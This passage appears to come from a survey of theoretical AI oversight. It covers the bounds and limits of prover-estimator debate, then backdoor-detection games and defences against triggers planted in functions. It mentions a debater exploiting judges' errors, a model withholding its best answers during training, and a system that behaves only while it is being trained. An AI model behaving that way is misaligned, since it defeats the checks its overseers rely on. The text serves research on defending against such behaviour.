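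Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a very large bound on the estimator's size, although they describe its computing needs as comparable to the prover's. The estimator is a Boolean circuit that can consult the prover at every gate, and its size is on the order of q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η² for inputs of length n. With five subclaims per round, five rounds, ρ = 4 and a target accuracy of 95%, this is about 7 × 10^17 n. A much smaller estimator may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

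The proof also shows only that the estimator exists, not that training would find it. It constructs the estimator by gradient descent with access to the correct answers, which would take exponential time to compute.

The current theorem dates from a July 2026 revision. An earlier preprint defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error.

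| Protocol | Computing power of the debaters | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Original debate | Unlimited | The honest side can find any flaw |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Polynomial | The first debater writes out the whole argument |
| Prover-estimator debate | More for the estimator than for the prover | The prover has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim |

All three protocols assume that the judge answers the small remaining questions correctly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the classical theory of interactive proofs also assumes that the checker carries out every check exactly, which people do not do.

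AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists further gaps. It refers to the earlier definition of stability, but most of its concerns still apply:

- Most real computations have at least one unstable point, such as a misreading of the question that spoils everything after it.
- Several pieces of evidence may look independent but come from the same source, which makes an argument seem more stable than it is.
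- People make systematic errors, and a debater could steer the debate towards questions that exploit them.
- A model could withhold its best answers during training so that training never reinforces them.
- If no debater can reach the correct answer, the theorems guarantee nothing. AISI would like a weaker guarantee that the model at least gives its honest best guess.

### Recognising a hidden change

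A checker may also face a network that someone has altered to misbehave on one secret input, called a trigger, which random tests would almost certainly miss. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study an easier task, in which the defender sees each input as it arrives and has to recognise the trigger. They define the task as a game:

1. An attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function f from a given class.
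2. The game draws a trigger at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function from the class, f*, that differs from f on the trigger but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability 1/2, and must say which.

The defender can read the full description of the function and draw labelled examples from it. The trigger must be random, because an attacker who could freely choose both functions and the trigger could make the original and altered versions look interchangeable.

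With unlimited computing power, the defender's chances depend almost entirely on the VC dimension d of the class. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best possible defender wins with probability between 1 − 15dε and 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, as long as these values are above 1/2. For d = 1,000 and ε = one in a million, that probability is between 98.5% and 99.95%. If ε is much larger than 1/d, the attacker can choose inputs that the class can label in every possible way and change one label without leaving any sign.

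The defence works by learning the function again. The defender draws about 1/(5ε) labelled examples, or 200,000 in this case, and uses them to predict the label of the input it has received. The alteration changes the label of at most a fraction ε of inputs, so there is at least an 80% chance that none of the examples has a changed label. The prediction is then based only on the original function's labels. The defender repeats this with new examples, takes a majority vote, and flags the input if the vote disagrees with the function's output.

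This also explains why efficient learnability implies efficient defence. The general method uses an exponential-time learning algorithm, but if the class has an efficient PAC learner, the defender can use that instead. The whole defence then runs in polynomial time, provided ε is small enough. Many classes of networks are hard to learn in the worst case, so this faster defence is not available for all of them.

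For decision trees, the defender can avoid learning if the inputs are uniformly random bits. It follows the input's path through the tree once and raises the alarm if the path is unusually long. Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the defender may be wrong 1% of the time. Only a fraction 2^−k of inputs follow any given path that checks k different bits. In the original tree, the leaves that each receive at most one input in 100,000 together receive at most 1% of inputs, because there are only 1,000 leaves.

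The trigger therefore almost certainly has a short path in the original tree. If its path in the altered tree were short too, many other inputs would follow both paths and also receive a changed label. When ε is below 10^−10, that would exceed the attacker's limit on changed labels, so the trigger's path in the altered tree must check at least 17 bits. The defender needs no examples and evaluates the tree only once. According to Christiano and colleagues, it is unknown whether anyone can efficiently learn such trees from uniformly random examples.

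Under cryptographic assumptions, there are classes of functions for which no efficient defender can detect every such change.

Christiano and colleagues study the game as an analogy for an AI system that cooperates in training but not when it recognises that training is over. The analogy is imperfect because the inputs on which such a system misbehaves need not be random. They doubt that a defence based on learning would help, since a similar learning process would have produced the misbehaviour. They have more hope for defences that examine how a function computes its output, as the decision-tree method does. However, a developer can observe all of training, so it has more information than the defender in the game.

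Nobody has found a natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. Christiano and colleagues suggest one candidate, the polynomial-size, logarithmic-depth Boolean circuits that define NC1. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn these circuits, but it is not known whether they can be defended efficiently.
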